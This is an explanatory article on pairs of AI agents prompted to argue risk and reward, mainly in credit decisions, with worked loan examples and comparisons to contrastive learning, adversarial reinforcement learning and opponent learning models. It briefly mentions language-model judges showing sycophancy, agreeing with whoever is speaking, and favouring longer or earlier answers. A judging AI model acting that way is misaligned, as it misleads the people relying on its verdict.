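# Opposed risk and reward agents in automated decisions: do they balance judgement or entrench bias?

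## How opposed risk and reward agents work

Opposed risk and reward agents are AI systems that argue opposite sides of the same decision. The reward agent presents the possible gains and the risk agent presents the possible losses. A judge (another model, a person or an arithmetic rule) then turns the two arguments into one answer. Developers have built such pairs for lending, share trading, medical diagnosis and robot planning, mostly from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Long before that, groups did something similar by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against a plan they already liked.

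The designer gives the two agents opposite slants in the hope that together they will reach a fairer judgement than one agent would alone. But cancelling these deliberate slants will not correct a mistake that both agents make, and the answer may then seem better reasoned than it is.

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) uses "agent" for any model instance that has an assigned role, writes messages and reads those of its peers, even if it cannot use tools or act on its own. Opposed risk and reward agents need only meet this definition.

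### A loan of 100

Suppose a bank can lend 100. If the borrower repays, the bank earns 15. If the borrower defaults, the bank loses 60 (it recovers the other 40 from collateral, say). Write *p* for the probability of default. The expected value of the loan, meaning the average result over many loans just like it, is

EV = 15(1 − *p*) − 60*p* = 15 − 75*p*

which reaches zero at *p* = 0.20. At 0.18 the loan makes 1.5 on average; at 0.24 it loses 3. A bank that cares only about the average lends below 0.20 and refuses above it.

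Few banks consider only the average outcome. Risk attitude is how much expected gain a decision maker will give up to avoid uncertainty, or to take it on. A cautious bank might require an expected gain of at least 3 before it risks losing 60, which lowers its cut-off to *p* = 0.16. A bold bank that accepts an expected loss of 3 for the chance to gain 15 lends up to *p* = 0.24.

If the bank turns an applicant down, it may have put *p* at 0.22 and applied the neutral cut-off, or put *p* at 0.18 and applied the cautious cut-off of 0.16. The applicant gets the same letter either way. Repayment records from many similar borrowers can show that 0.22 was too high, but no record can show that a cut-off of 0.16 was wrong, because the cut-off is a preference. Only the principal (the party for whom the system decides, here the bank's owners) can say whether it reflects the caution they want. An opposed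 pair of agents can move the estimate or the cut-off, and someone who sees only "lend" or "refuse" cannot tell which one it moved.

Checking the estimate takes many loans, since one borrower either defaults or doesn't. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 18 in 100 of the applicants it gives 0.18 should default. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a system that gave every applicant the bank's overall default rate would be calibrated but useless for choosing among them. Near the cut-off, though, poor calibration costs the bank money directly. If a system gives 0.18 to borrowers who default 24 times in 100, the bank expects to make 1.5 on each loan but loses 3 on average.

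### From shared evidence to one answer

The closest published match to this loan is the system in *Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which assesses whether companies can repay their debts. It uses six copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o in two teams of three, plus a seventh agent that writes the report. It follows a school debating format named after the philosopher Karl Popper.

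Both teams start from the same database of company information, which four of the six debaters may supplement with web searches. They also share a guideline that fixes in advance how to read ten factors. For instance, it counts government support and rising search traffic for the company as favourable, and fierce competition as adverse. This first step can shift *p* further than any later one, and it shifts *p* for both teams at once. If the database omits the fact that the firm's largest customer has just gone out of business, and no search finds it, neither team will raise it. The guideline can also mislead both teams. A scandal increases search traffic too, but they start from the rule that more searches mean a sounder borrower. Both examples are shared errors, meaning mistakes that both agents make in the same direction. Running every debater on the same model makes such errors more likely,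 because the other copies will probably misread a passage that one copy misreads.

The agents then receive opposed instructions. Lee and colleagues cast one team's speakers as "optimistic" analysts, who must argue that the company's capacity to repay will improve, and the other's as "pessimistic" analysts, who must argue that it is at risk. An agent's role offset is the slant it shows because it was instructed to. Suppose a neutral reading of the file puts *p* at 0.18, and the instructions lower the reward agent's figure by 0.08 and raise the risk agent's by 0.08. The reward agent then argues for 0.10 and the risk agent for 0.26.

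The effect of opposed instructions depends on which part of the decision they target. The credit prompts concern repayment, so they shift the estimate, while a prompt that asks an agent to love or hate gambles shifts the cut-off. Some systems divide the work so that the two sides hardly estimate the same thing. *MASCA* (Jajoo, Chitale and Aggarwal, 2025), a credit-scoring system, sets three risk agents against one "reward modeler". The risk agents study credit history, income and debts, while the reward modeler works out the interest income and lists the applicant's strengths. In the loan example, the risk side mostly estimates *p* and the reward side mostly estimates the 15. This is as much a division of labour as an argument, and the agents' prompts contain no step in which either side answers the other.

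In the credit debate, the optimists open with one claim, at least three favourable factors, dated sources for each, and the conditions that would refute the claim. The pessimists ask three questions about that case, then open their own in the same form. Opening cases can improve the estimate by forcing someone to look for evidence that a single reader would have skimmed past. The optimists always speak first and the pessimists always speak last, and this order may matter too. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of debating language models and noted that early contributions can anchor what follows, though few experimenters control for it.

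Rebuttals follow, and they are the pair's best chance to remove a mistake. If the reward agent relies on a certification that has lapsed, the risk agent can point that out and the item is dropped. This works only where one side sees what the other missed. The closing speakers also don't see the other side's rebuttal. In the published prompts, the optimists' closing speaker receives the optimists' opening case and rebuttal, the pessimists' questions about the opening case, and the optimists' questions about the pessimists' rebuttal, but not the pessimists' rebuttal itself. The pessimists' closing speaker receives the equivalent material. Each closing statement therefore sums up a case without the strongest reply to it, and only the agent that compiles the final report reads everything.

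That leaves aggregation, the step that turns two cases into a decision. An average is the simplest rule. If the true probability is *p*, the shared error is *s*, and the role offsets are *a* for the reward agent and *b* for the risk agent, then the two agents argue for *p* + *s* − *a* and *p* + *s* + *b*, and their average is

*p* + *s* + (*b* − *a*)/2

Averaging the two agents' estimates cancels equal and opposite offsets but leaves any error the agents share. Suppose a borrower's true probability of default is 0.24, but both agents miss the lost customer and underestimate the probability by 0.06. With offsets of 0.08 in opposite directions, they argue for 0.10 and 0.26. The average is 0.18, and the bank makes a losing loan after what looks like a vigorous debate. If the offsets are unequal, the average also includes part of the designer's own slant.

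A veto behaves quite differently. The table applies three rules to three applicants, with offsets of 0.08 each way and no shared error.

| Neutral estimate of *p* | Expected value | Reward agent | Risk agent | Average below 0.20 | Both must approve (veto) | One approval is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | lend | lend | lend |
| 0.18 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | lend | refuse | lend |
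| 0.24 | −3 | 0.16 | 0.32 | refuse | refuse | lend |

Under the veto, the bank lends only when the neutral estimate is below 0.12, so it requires an expected gain of at least 6 on every loan. When one approval is enough, it lends up to 0.28 and accepts an expected loss of up to 6. Nobody chose these risk attitudes, which result from the offsets and the rule together. The veto would have prevented the losing loan to the borrower at 0.24, but only by accident, and it would also turn away borrowers at 0.15, who bring an expected gain of 3.75 each.

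Averaging choices is different from averaging estimates. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), two agents each choose one of nine spots along a line where better food comes with more danger from a predator, and the pair ends up at the midpoint. The agents know the rewards but must learn the danger from experience, so a cautious choice can reflect a high estimate of the danger or a low appetite for risk. A yes-or-no loan decision has no midpoint unless the bank lends 50 instead of 100. The smaller loan earns 7.5 or loses 30, so it still breaks even at a default probability of 0.20, and a wrong estimate leads to the same mistake at half the size.

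A judge that reads the arguments can in principle do better than any of these formulas, because it can detect that one case rests on a lapsed certificate and the other doesn't. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which considers models as legal decision tools, says a judge has to be open to both parties' arguments and still exercise its own judgement. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) lists known weaknesses of language models that make this harder: a preference for longer answers, a preference for answers in a certain position, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking. If three risk agents write against one reward agent, the preference for longer answers could by itself make the bank more cautious.

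Working systems differ widely at this last step. In *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a facilitator decides whether a "bull" or a "bear" has prevailed. Jajoo and colleagues use an optimiser to compute a ratio of risk to reward, weighted if necessary, and compare it with preset thresholds before a final agent approves or rejects the loan. Whoever sets those weights and thresholds also sets the bank's attitude to risk, perhaps without noticing. Motger and colleagues found one design that always adopts the output of its "harmless" agent, which comes close to always favouring caution. The credit debate produces a report that lays out both sides without naming a winner, and a loan officer decides.

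### Assigned sides, consensus, and two roles in one prompt

The debates described so far are assigned-side debates, in which each agent must defend a fixed position and a judge decides. Most published tests of "multi-agent debate" study consensus debate instead, in which agents read one another's answers and may change their own. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), for example, models give verdicts on moral dilemmas, see each other's verdicts and explanations, and continue until they agree or complete four rounds. They are instructed to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and may change their minds, but not merely for the sake of agreement.

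*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) traces debate before a judge to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. It treats exchange-and-revise debate as a later attempt to get better answers. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for debating models, divides methods the same way and presents the adversarial kind as a remedy for groupthink.

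*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) writes the difference down as goals. Let *Y* be the true answer to a yes-or-no question, *Y*_A and *Y*_B the two debaters' answers, and *Y*_J the judge's. Leaving out what each party already knows, an agent in an assigned-side debate maximises P(*Y*_J = *Y*_A), the probability that the judge ends up with its answer. In a consensus debate both agents maximise P(*Y*_A = *Y*_B), the probability that they agree. The true answer *Y* appears in neither goal. In an assigned-side debate it comes in through the judge, whose task is to match it, so the quality of the outcome hangs on the judge. In a consensus debate, so defined, only the agents' prior leaning towards correct answers keeps them near it. (The same paper defines a further kind in which each message counts for the information it carries about *Y*, which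 is presumably what everyone would like to have.)

Consensus debate can go wrong through convergence, in which agents move towards one answer as they read one another's responses. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* measures convergence as the fall in the variance of forecasts from round to round. Two agents that start at 0.10 and 0.26 and finish at 0.17 and 0.19 have converged, but their average is still 0.18. If the true figure is 0.24, that average is off by 0.06 both before and after the debate.

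Motger and colleagues' review suggests that much of the published evidence on debate comes from designs unlike an opposed pair. The review covers 141 studies containing 151 debate designs. In 53.6% of the designs, the agents have no persona beyond the general task prompt. The agents decide collectively in 52.3%, while a judge decides in 39.1%. In 81.5%, all the agents in a debate run on the same underlying model. These figures don't directly count designs with assigned sides, but they suggest that a reported success or failure of debate is more likely to involve agents that can change their positions. Majority vote was the most common decision rule among the 97 designs that stated one, at 46.4%, but an opposed pair can't use it because two agents on fixed sides always tie.

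Some designs sit in between. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) includes prompts for an "angel" who answers the question and a "devil" whose instructions begin "You disagree with my answer." A moderator picks a side or calls another round. The devil opposes whatever the angel says, so it would argue for lending if the angel wanted to refuse the loan. A risk agent, by contrast, argues against lending regardless of what the other agents have said.

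One way to save computation is to drop the second agent and ask a single agent to cover both sides. Lee and colleagues compared this version with their debate on three South Korean companies. The single agent took about 12 seconds per company and the debate about 92. Five credit professionals, who didn't know which system had written which report, gave the debate's reports a median of 4 out of 5 for both adequate explanation and practical use, against 3 for the single agent's. Their ratings for trustworthiness didn't differ significantly. The debate's arguments were up to three levels deep, while the single agent's had only one level. This is decent evidence that the debate produces more useful reports, but not that it improves the estimate, because nobody checked the reports against what the companies went on to repay.

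The other shortcut is to give one model both roles in the same prompt. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, tested this on five small and mid-sized models with eight pairs of opposite roles, including a "bold risk-taker" and a "cautious risk-avoider". The prompt gave both roles equal standing. Of the answers, 45% took one side, 30% looked like compromises and 23% presented the two views separately. When the models were asked directly, they identified the conflict between the roles in 72% of cases, but only 22% of their ordinary answers mentioned it.

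Even the compromises often favoured one role. A separate model scored each answer from −2 (fully one role) to +2 (fully the other), and 35% of the 4,348 compromises fell off the midpoint. A second scoring model put that share at 54%. For the bold and cautious pair, 22% of the compromises leaned bold and 3% leaned cautious. The order of the roles also affected the scores. Across all answers for that pair, the average was −0.55, on the bold side, when the prompt named the risk-taker first, and +0.09 when it named the risk-avoider first. A bank that used such a prompt could change its lending decisions by reversing the order of the roles. Using separate agents doesn't remove this problem, since a judge can also favour one side, but it leaves two written cases that someone can compare with the verdict.

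### Measuring balance and entrenched bias

Jajoo and colleagues write that their two teams allow a "direct, balanced comparison between risk and reward assessments". "Balanced" could mean a less slanted estimate. A researcher could test this by measuring how far the system's *p* is above or below the observed default rate across many loans with known outcomes, and checking whether the gap is smaller than for one neutral agent with the same evidence. The comparison should be with a neutral agent because beating an agent told to be optimistic proves very little. Jajoo and colleagues' ablations, which tested simplified versions of the system, changed the number of layers of agents, so they don't isolate the effect of the opposition.

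"Balanced" could also mean a risk level nearer the one the principal wants, measured by the cut-off implied by the system's approvals. If the bank's owners asked for 0.16, a pair that averages its estimates and lends up to 0.20 has a cut-off 0.04 too high, and the veto pair in the table, which stops at 0.12, has one 0.04 too low. Default records can't show which of the two is preferable.

Some forms of entrenched bias can also be measured. In one, the agents' shared errors survive the debate and confidence in them increases. For example, the agents might estimate 0.18 with a wide margin of error before the debate and 0.18 with almost none after it, when the true value is 0.24. This can't be detected from a single loan, but a tester can find it by checking calibration across many loans before and after the debate and looking separately at the cases where both agents erred in the same direction.

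The other form is a hidden lean in the compromise. If the agents argue for 0.10 and 0.26 and a report described as balanced settles on 0.14, the result is 0.04 below the midpoint, towards lending, and the reader can't tell. A single lean doesn't prove bias, because the reward agent may have had the better evidence, and a judge that always chose the midpoint would be ignoring the arguments. A lean is evidence of bias when it persists across a set of cases that gives no reason to favour either side. For *Silent Arbitration*, Lee and colleagues wrote twenty tasks for each pair of roles, ten designed to favour each role, so that a consistent lean couldn't come from the questions.

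## What contrastive learning does and what carries over

An opposed pair of agents resembles contrastive learning, a way of training a neural network on examples of things that belong together and things that don't. Both put alternatives side by side so that the differences stand out. But in contrastive learning, something outside the network marks which alternative is right, and a pair of agents that differ only in their instructions lacks this.

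### Pulling together and pushing apart

Suppose a bank wants to search its loan files by meaning. It trains an encoder, a network that turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar content get similar lists. Each training step starts from one file, called the anchor. A program deletes a few paragraphs from a copy of that file to make the positive. Files on other companies are the negatives. Training aims to move the positive's list closer to the anchor's and the negatives' lists further away.

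A standard formula for this is InfoNCE (information noise contrastive estimation), which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. For an anchor *x*, a positive *x*⁺ and a temperature *t*,

loss = −log [ exp(sim(*x*, *x*⁺)/*t*) / Σ exp(sim(*x*, *x*ⱼ)/*t*) ]

The sum runs over all the candidates, including the positive, and sim is a similarity score between −1 and 1. The fraction is the probability that the encoder gives to the positive among the candidates, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss. Here are three candidates with *t* = 0.5.

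| Candidate | Similarity to anchor | exp(sim/*t*) | Share of the sum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited copy of the file (positive) | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.52 | −0.96 |
| A competitor's file (negative) | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.35 | +0.70 |
| An unrelated firm's file (negative) | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.13 | +0.26 |

The loss is −log 0.52, or 0.65. An encoder that gave all three files equal shares would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

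The gradient in the last column is the rate at which the loss changes as each similarity rises, and training moves each similarity the opposite way. *Cascading Circle Loss* (2026), which concerns the ranking of legal documents, writes it out: (share − 1)/*t* for the positive and share/*t* for each negative. The positive's gradient is always below zero, so training always pulls it towards the anchor. It always pushes the negatives away, each in proportion to its share. A step of a tenth of the gradient would move the three similarities to 0.90, 0.53 and 0.07 and cut the loss to 0.52. (In practice training adjusts the encoder's weights, and the similarities follow less neatly.)

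The competitor's file gets almost three times the push of the unrelated one because it is easier to confuse with the anchor. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) calls this property "hardness-aware". Lowering the temperature to 0.1 would put 99% of the push on the competitor's file. This is the most attractive part of the analogy with debate, because a good risk agent would also focus on the few points that could change the decision rather than list everything that might go wrong with any loan.

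### Where the label comes from

If someone mistakenly marks the competitor's file as the positive and the similarities stay the same, the loss becomes 1.05. The competitor's gradient is −1.30 and the edited copy's is +1.04, so training pulls the competitor's file closer and pushes the edited copy away. The formula works the same way whichever file is marked as the positive, so the label is the only source of information about which file is right.

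That label doesn't have to come from a person. As *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) explains, an altered version of an item can stand in for the missing label. In the bank's case, the program that made the edited copy records which file it came from. But the network then learns whatever helps it predict which items the rule pairs. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* shows that the optimal score for a candidate is proportional to how much more often it appears with this anchor than in general. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise analyses training as matching the network to the process that samples the pairs. If the bank paired files by the loan officer who wrote them, its encoder would learn to recognise loan officers.

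*A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes the harm done by false negatives, which are items labelled as different although they show the same thing. For example, training might pull a picture of a cat's head towards that cat's fur and push it away from very similar fur in a picture of another cat. The network then loses useful information and learns more slowly.

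In a role-prompted pair, the designer labels one agent the optimist and the other the pessimist before anyone opens the file. The pessimist argues against every loan, including those that borrowers go on to repay, so its label doesn't indicate which side is right in a given case. The debate doesn't change either agent's weights. A judge's preference for the pessimist's case is one more estimate from the same file, perhaps made by another copy of the same model.

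So the contrast between the agents can reveal considerations, such as a lapsed certificate, but it provides no signal for correcting errors. The two agents that overlooked the lost customer argued for default probabilities of 0.10 and 0.26, and they would have argued for the same figures whether the true probability was 0.18, 0.24 or 0.40.

The analogy is also weak because InfoNCE is designed for one positive, while a loan file often has true points on both sides. It isn't obvious that either agent's whole case should count as the positive. *Cascading Circle Loss* points out that items of intermediate relevance get no gradient from InfoNCE.

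*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses the debate itself to produce training labels, with no outside supervision. Clones of one model debate, and training treats the reasoning behind the majority's answer as preferred and the dissenters' reasoning as not preferred. This is reasonable where the majority is usually right. But if most of the clones share an error, training will push the model away from the reasoning of any dissenter who got the answer right.

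### Training on conflicting answers

Mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, so they can supply the missing label. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, used them to train language models on their own disagreements, a method they call self-debate reinforcement learning. (Reinforcement learning is training by reward.)

The model writes eight solutions to each problem. The training program discards problems that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because they offer nothing to compare. It then picks two solutions, either at random or one from each of the two most common answers. The model sees both, with instructions to find where they conflict, criticise the faulty steps, and either defend its earlier answer or switch. Each final answer earns +1 if correct and −1 if not. The same rewards apply to the original eight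 solutions, so the model learns to solve problems alone as well as to debate them.

When the program picks solutions by how common their answers are, it also shuffles their order. The most common answer is usually more likely to be right, so if its solution always came first, the model could earn rewards by choosing the first solution.

Liu and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on single solutions. In the main test, five copies of a model answered alone, then read one another's answers and revised their own once. The researchers took a majority vote before and after the revision. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with training pairs chosen by how common the answers were.

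| Model | Training | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | single solutions | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | single solutions | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | single solutions | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

For the largest model, debate lowered accuracy by 0.6 points after ordinary training and raised it by 4.9 points after self-debate training. Self-debate uses more computation per step, which might have explained the gain, so Liu and colleagues also stopped the 4B model's self-debate training early, when it had used less total computation than the ordinary run. The model still reached 55.8% after debate, compared with 52.9% for the ordinary run, even though its vote before debate was a point less accurate. The 4B model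 trained with self-debate also changed wrong answers to right ones more often on all four sets, and right answers to wrong ones less often on three. This is good evidence that the model got better at telling a sound argument from an unsound one.

They explain the gain with what they call critique advantage, the weight that an agent's own criticism gives to the correct answer beyond what its current belief would give. Suppose an agent has 10 units of belief, with 4 on the correct answer, for a belief of 0.40. Five peers' answers add 5 units, on average 2 of them on the correct answer, and the agent's own criticism adds 2 more. If the agent splits those 2 units according to its current belief, 0.8 goes to the correct answer and its belief stays at 6.8/17 = 0.40. This is an instance of the martingale result, which applies when debate carries no signal. If training raises that 0.8 to 1.2, the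 agent's belief becomes 7.2/17, or about 0.42. The gains shrink in later rounds as the units accumulate, and the agents' answers grow more alike, which makes the vote less useful. On most of the problem sets, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

Some evidence on whether this carries over to an opposed pair comes from Liu and colleagues' test of prompts that assign the debaters roles. Self-debate training raised the 4B model's average accuracy after three rounds from 48.3% to 50.7%, a smaller gain than in the main test. On four sets of questions outside mathematics, including everyday reasoning and medicine, training raised accuracy after debate from 70.7% to 73.8%, mostly because the answers before debate were better. The debate itself added 0.2 points, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. When the models summarised news articles, each round of debate made the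 summaries less like the reference versions, whichever training the models had received.

Loan decisions are harder to learn from than arithmetic problems. A borrower with an 18% chance of default may still default, so a reward of +1 or −1 based on the outcome would sometimes penalise a sound decision. The bank also never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Other systems take their labels from outside the debate in different ways. *Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses debate only to prepare training data. A weak model answers questions from retrieved documents that may be misleading, and a stronger model criticises it. The researchers then label the debate's answers as positive or negative by checking them against a known correct answer. Training raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, and the finished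 model works alone.

*OMAC* (Li, Hasson and Ghosh, 2026) uses scores on training tasks as labels. The system tests several versions of an agent's instructions within a team, then gives a language model one of the best and one of the worst and asks it to explain the gap and write a better version. In the paper's example, the comparison suggests that a programming agent does better when its instructions require comments in the code. A bank could compare prompts for its risk agent in the same way, but it would need to score them on loans with known outcomes, because scoring them on persuasiveness would make the agent more persuasive and not necessarily more accurate.

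### A risk-averse driver and a risk-seeking adversary

Researchers in reinforcement learning set agents with different attitudes to risk against each other well before this was done with language models. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained a "protagonist" to drive a simulated racing car while an adversary tried to slow it down or crash it. The protagonist controlled the car for ten steps, then the adversary for one. Good driving earned small rewards, while crashing or getting stuck brought a penalty of 2.5. The protagonist learned from these rewards and penalties, and the adversary learned from the same values with the signs reversed.

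Ten linked networks estimated the value *Q* of each action, and Pan and colleagues took the variance of the ten estimates as the measure of risk. The protagonist ranked actions by

*Q* − *λ* × variance

and the adversary, using its own values, by *Q* + *λ* × variance, with *λ* set to 0.1. Suppose overtaking has an average value of 1.0 and a variance of 4, and staying behind has an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.5. The adjusted values are 0.6 and 0.75, so the cautious driver stays behind.

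Pan and colleagues then tested the drivers against a trained adversary. An ordinary learner's best average crash score per episode was −4.0 (zero means no crashes). Training against an adversary without the variance terms improved this to −1.0, and the full method improved it to −0.1. With random disturbances in place of an adversary, a risk-averse driver scored −2.0. With no disturbance at all, the ordinary learner scored −0.80 and the full method −0.08, so the driver had learned more than how to handle this opponent. These are best scores rather than typical ones, and all come from a single simulated track.

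This resembles a risk agent facing a reward agent, except that nobody averages the two drivers' views and only the protagonist goes on to drive. The adversary creates dangerous situations during training, and the simulator determines what counts as a crash. A shared error can still survive. The ten networks have the same early layers, and if all ten make the same error about a bend, the variance is zero and the formula treats the bend as safe.

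Later researchers found that training against a stronger adversary doesn't always produce a better agent. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with simulated walking, hopping and running machines and a balancing pole. An unrestrained adversary kept knocking the walker over, so the walker spent much of its training in states from which it could learn little. Their adversary loses reward when the machine is already unstable, so it learns to ease off. When they made the adversary attack harder at those moments instead, training became unstable and the final results were worse.

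The full method also had the highest average score on all four tasks when a new adversary attacked the finished controllers. On the walking task it scored 300, against 258 for the original adversarial method, but the standard deviations over five runs were 47 and 50, so the size of that advantage is uncertain. On the pole-balancing task the two methods scored almost the same. A lender could run into the first problem too. If its risk agent blocks nearly every loan, the lender collects few repayment records and can't learn which of the blocked loans were good.

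Wu and colleagues also studied a rule that resembles a veto. Many reinforcement learning systems keep two estimates of an action's value and use the lower one, because single estimates tend to be too high. If the estimates are 60 and 100 and the true value is 80, the rule gives 60, which is 20 too low. So when an adversary makes the estimates diverge, the rule consistently underestimates the action's value, which nobody intended. Wu and colleagues added a penalty on large disagreements, which helped most at a moderate strength.

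In *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues (2024) made the degree of pessimism adjustable and found that the best setting depended on the task. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) describes systems that tune pessimism as they learn. Some measure the error in their own value estimates, and one tries different levels and keeps those that earn more reward. In an opposed pair of language models, the designer sets the level by choosing words like "cautious", and later results do not change it.

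### Optimistic and pessimistic learners

Two learners can lean in opposite directions and still both answer to the facts. In temporal-difference learning, a learner predicts a reward, compares it with what arrives, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a version, due to Mihatsch and Neuneier in 2002, with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. If *V* is the prediction and *o* the outcome, then

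*V* ← *V* + *η*₊(*o* − *V*) when the outcome is at least as good as predicted

*V* ← *V* + *η*₋(*o* − *V*) when it is worse

Let *V* be the predicted chance that a borrower repays, with *o* = 1 for repayment and *o* = 0 for default. An optimist has learning rates of 0.2 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones, and a pessimist has the reverse. If both start at 0.50, a repayment moves the optimist to 0.60 and the pessimist to 0.55, while a default moves the optimist to 0.45 and the pessimist to 0.40.

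Over many loans, each learner settles around the point where its upward and downward corrections cancel. If borrowers repay with probability *q*, that point is

*V* = *η*₊*q* / (*η*₊*q* + *η*₋(1 − *q*))

The table turns the results into default probabilities.

| True default probability | Optimist | Pessimist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

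When the true risk rises, both estimates rise with it, whereas prompted agents that overlooked the change would keep arguing for 0.10 and 0.26. The plain average is still about 0.02 too high, enough to reject a profitable loan with a true risk of 0.18. But the optimist's odds of repayment are always twice the true odds and the pessimist's are always half, so the square root of their product is exactly the true odds. Prompted agents' estimates can't be corrected this way because a prompt to be "pessimistic" doesn't set the size of the slant.

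Neuroscientists use models of this kind to explain how brains learn from reward. The model in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* has two sets of predicted values, representing two groups of cells in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. One version subtracts the two predictions combined from the actual reward and uses this single error to correct both sets at different rates. The outcome therefore corrects the pair as a whole, which is closer to what designers of opposed agents want.

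*Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* describes a theory in which cells that give more weight to good surprises come to predict higher rewards than cells that give more weight to bad ones. According to *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, such cells together can cover the whole range of outcomes, which a single average would hide. This alone might make it worth having both an optimist and a pessimist, since a loan that returns 5 every time can have the same average as one that either returns 15 or loses 60.

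The case for opposition in the brain is still incomplete. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* finds that dopamine signals lean positive or negative depending on the region, but does not establish whether this theory explains the difference. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* notes that most research has described the opposed effects without examining what advantage they bring.

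All these learners depend on accurate records of outcomes. If the bank records a rescheduled loan as repaid, the optimistic and pessimistic agents will both gradually learn the same mistake.

### Comparing a firm with its peers

Some systems use contrast only when they answer a question, without any training. Elahi (2025), in *Identifying Financial Risk Information Using RAG with a Contrastive Insight*, wanted to find the risks that matter most for a particular company. A 2025 version for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, is titled *Identifying Financial Risk Information with Contrastive Reasoning*. Company filings are full of standard warnings about cybersecurity or supply chains, and a search system will find them whether or not they matter much for that company.

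Elahi's system searches the annual and quarterly reports and earnings calls of companies in the S&P 500 share index. One language model extracts risks from each passage, and another merges them into a list. In the baseline version, a final model picks the most important risks from the company's own list. In the contrastive version, the final model also gets similar companies' risk lists and must choose the three to five risks most important and most specific to the company being analysed. The similar companies serve as negatives that are hard to tell from the anchor.

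Elahi compared the results with risks in research reports by human analysts, scoring the overlap in wording and meaning. The contrastive version scored slightly higher with all three final models. The share of the analysts' words that reappeared rose from 19.4% to 21.8% with GPT-4.1 and from 18.7% to 19.0% with GPT-4o. A score for similarity of meaning rose from 0.150 to 0.156 with GPT-4.1 and barely changed with GPT-4o.

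The contrastive prompt also tells the model to avoid generic risks, so the comparison with peers may not explain all of the improvement. Elahi acknowledges that these scores measure resemblance to the analysts' text and can't show whether a company is exposed to the listed risks. If the analysts overlooked a danger, a system that found it would not score higher for doing so.

Comparing companies with their peers plays down whatever they have in common. If every lender in a group has lent heavily against the same kind of property, the comparison would play down that exposure, even though it could ruin them all. Elahi's system didn't remove every common risk, and its results for oilfield companies still included swings in commodity prices. A related method puts a question and its inverted form to the same model, but comparing the answers won't reveal a mistake that affects both equally.

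## Theory of when opposition removes error

Besides the shared error and the role offset, each agent's estimate contains some random noise, which makes two runs of the same model on the same file come out differently. The agent's estimate of the default probability is therefore

estimate = *p* + *β* + *δ* + *ε*

where *p* is the true probability, *β* the shared error, *δ* the role offset and *ε* the agent's own noise. Since averaging leaves the shared error alone, the value of an opposed pair depends on whether the opposition does anything that averaging can't.

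### The average of two slanted estimates

Suppose the true probability of default is 0.24, but the file makes the borrower look healthier than it is, so *β* = −0.08 for both agents. With offsets of 0.10 each way and no noise, the risk agent argues for 0.26 and the reward agent for 0.06. The average is 0.16, so the bank approves a loan it should refuse. A single neutral agent with the same file would also estimate 0.16.

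Unequal offsets help only if someone knows the direction of the shared error, and anyone who knows that can correct a single neutral estimate directly. The risk agent came within 0.02 of the truth here. If its offset were +0.26 and the reward agent's stayed at −0.10, the offsets would average +0.08 and cancel the shared error exactly. But if the file had made the borrower look worse than it was, with *β* = +0.08, the same offsets would put the average 0.16 too high. If the shared error is equally likely to go either way, the unequal pair has a mean squared error of 0.0128, twice the balanced pair's 0.0064.

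Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found a similar problem inside single language models. They asked factual questions in opposed wordings, such as what evidence supports a claim and what evidence challenges it, and the wording often determined whether the answer was right. They could shift a model's internal activity towards either stance, but they couldn't know in advance which direction or strength a question needed. When they gave a range of shifts equal weight, accuracy was 13% to 39%, depending on the model and the wording. When the weights depended on the question's wording, accuracy was 39% to 85%.

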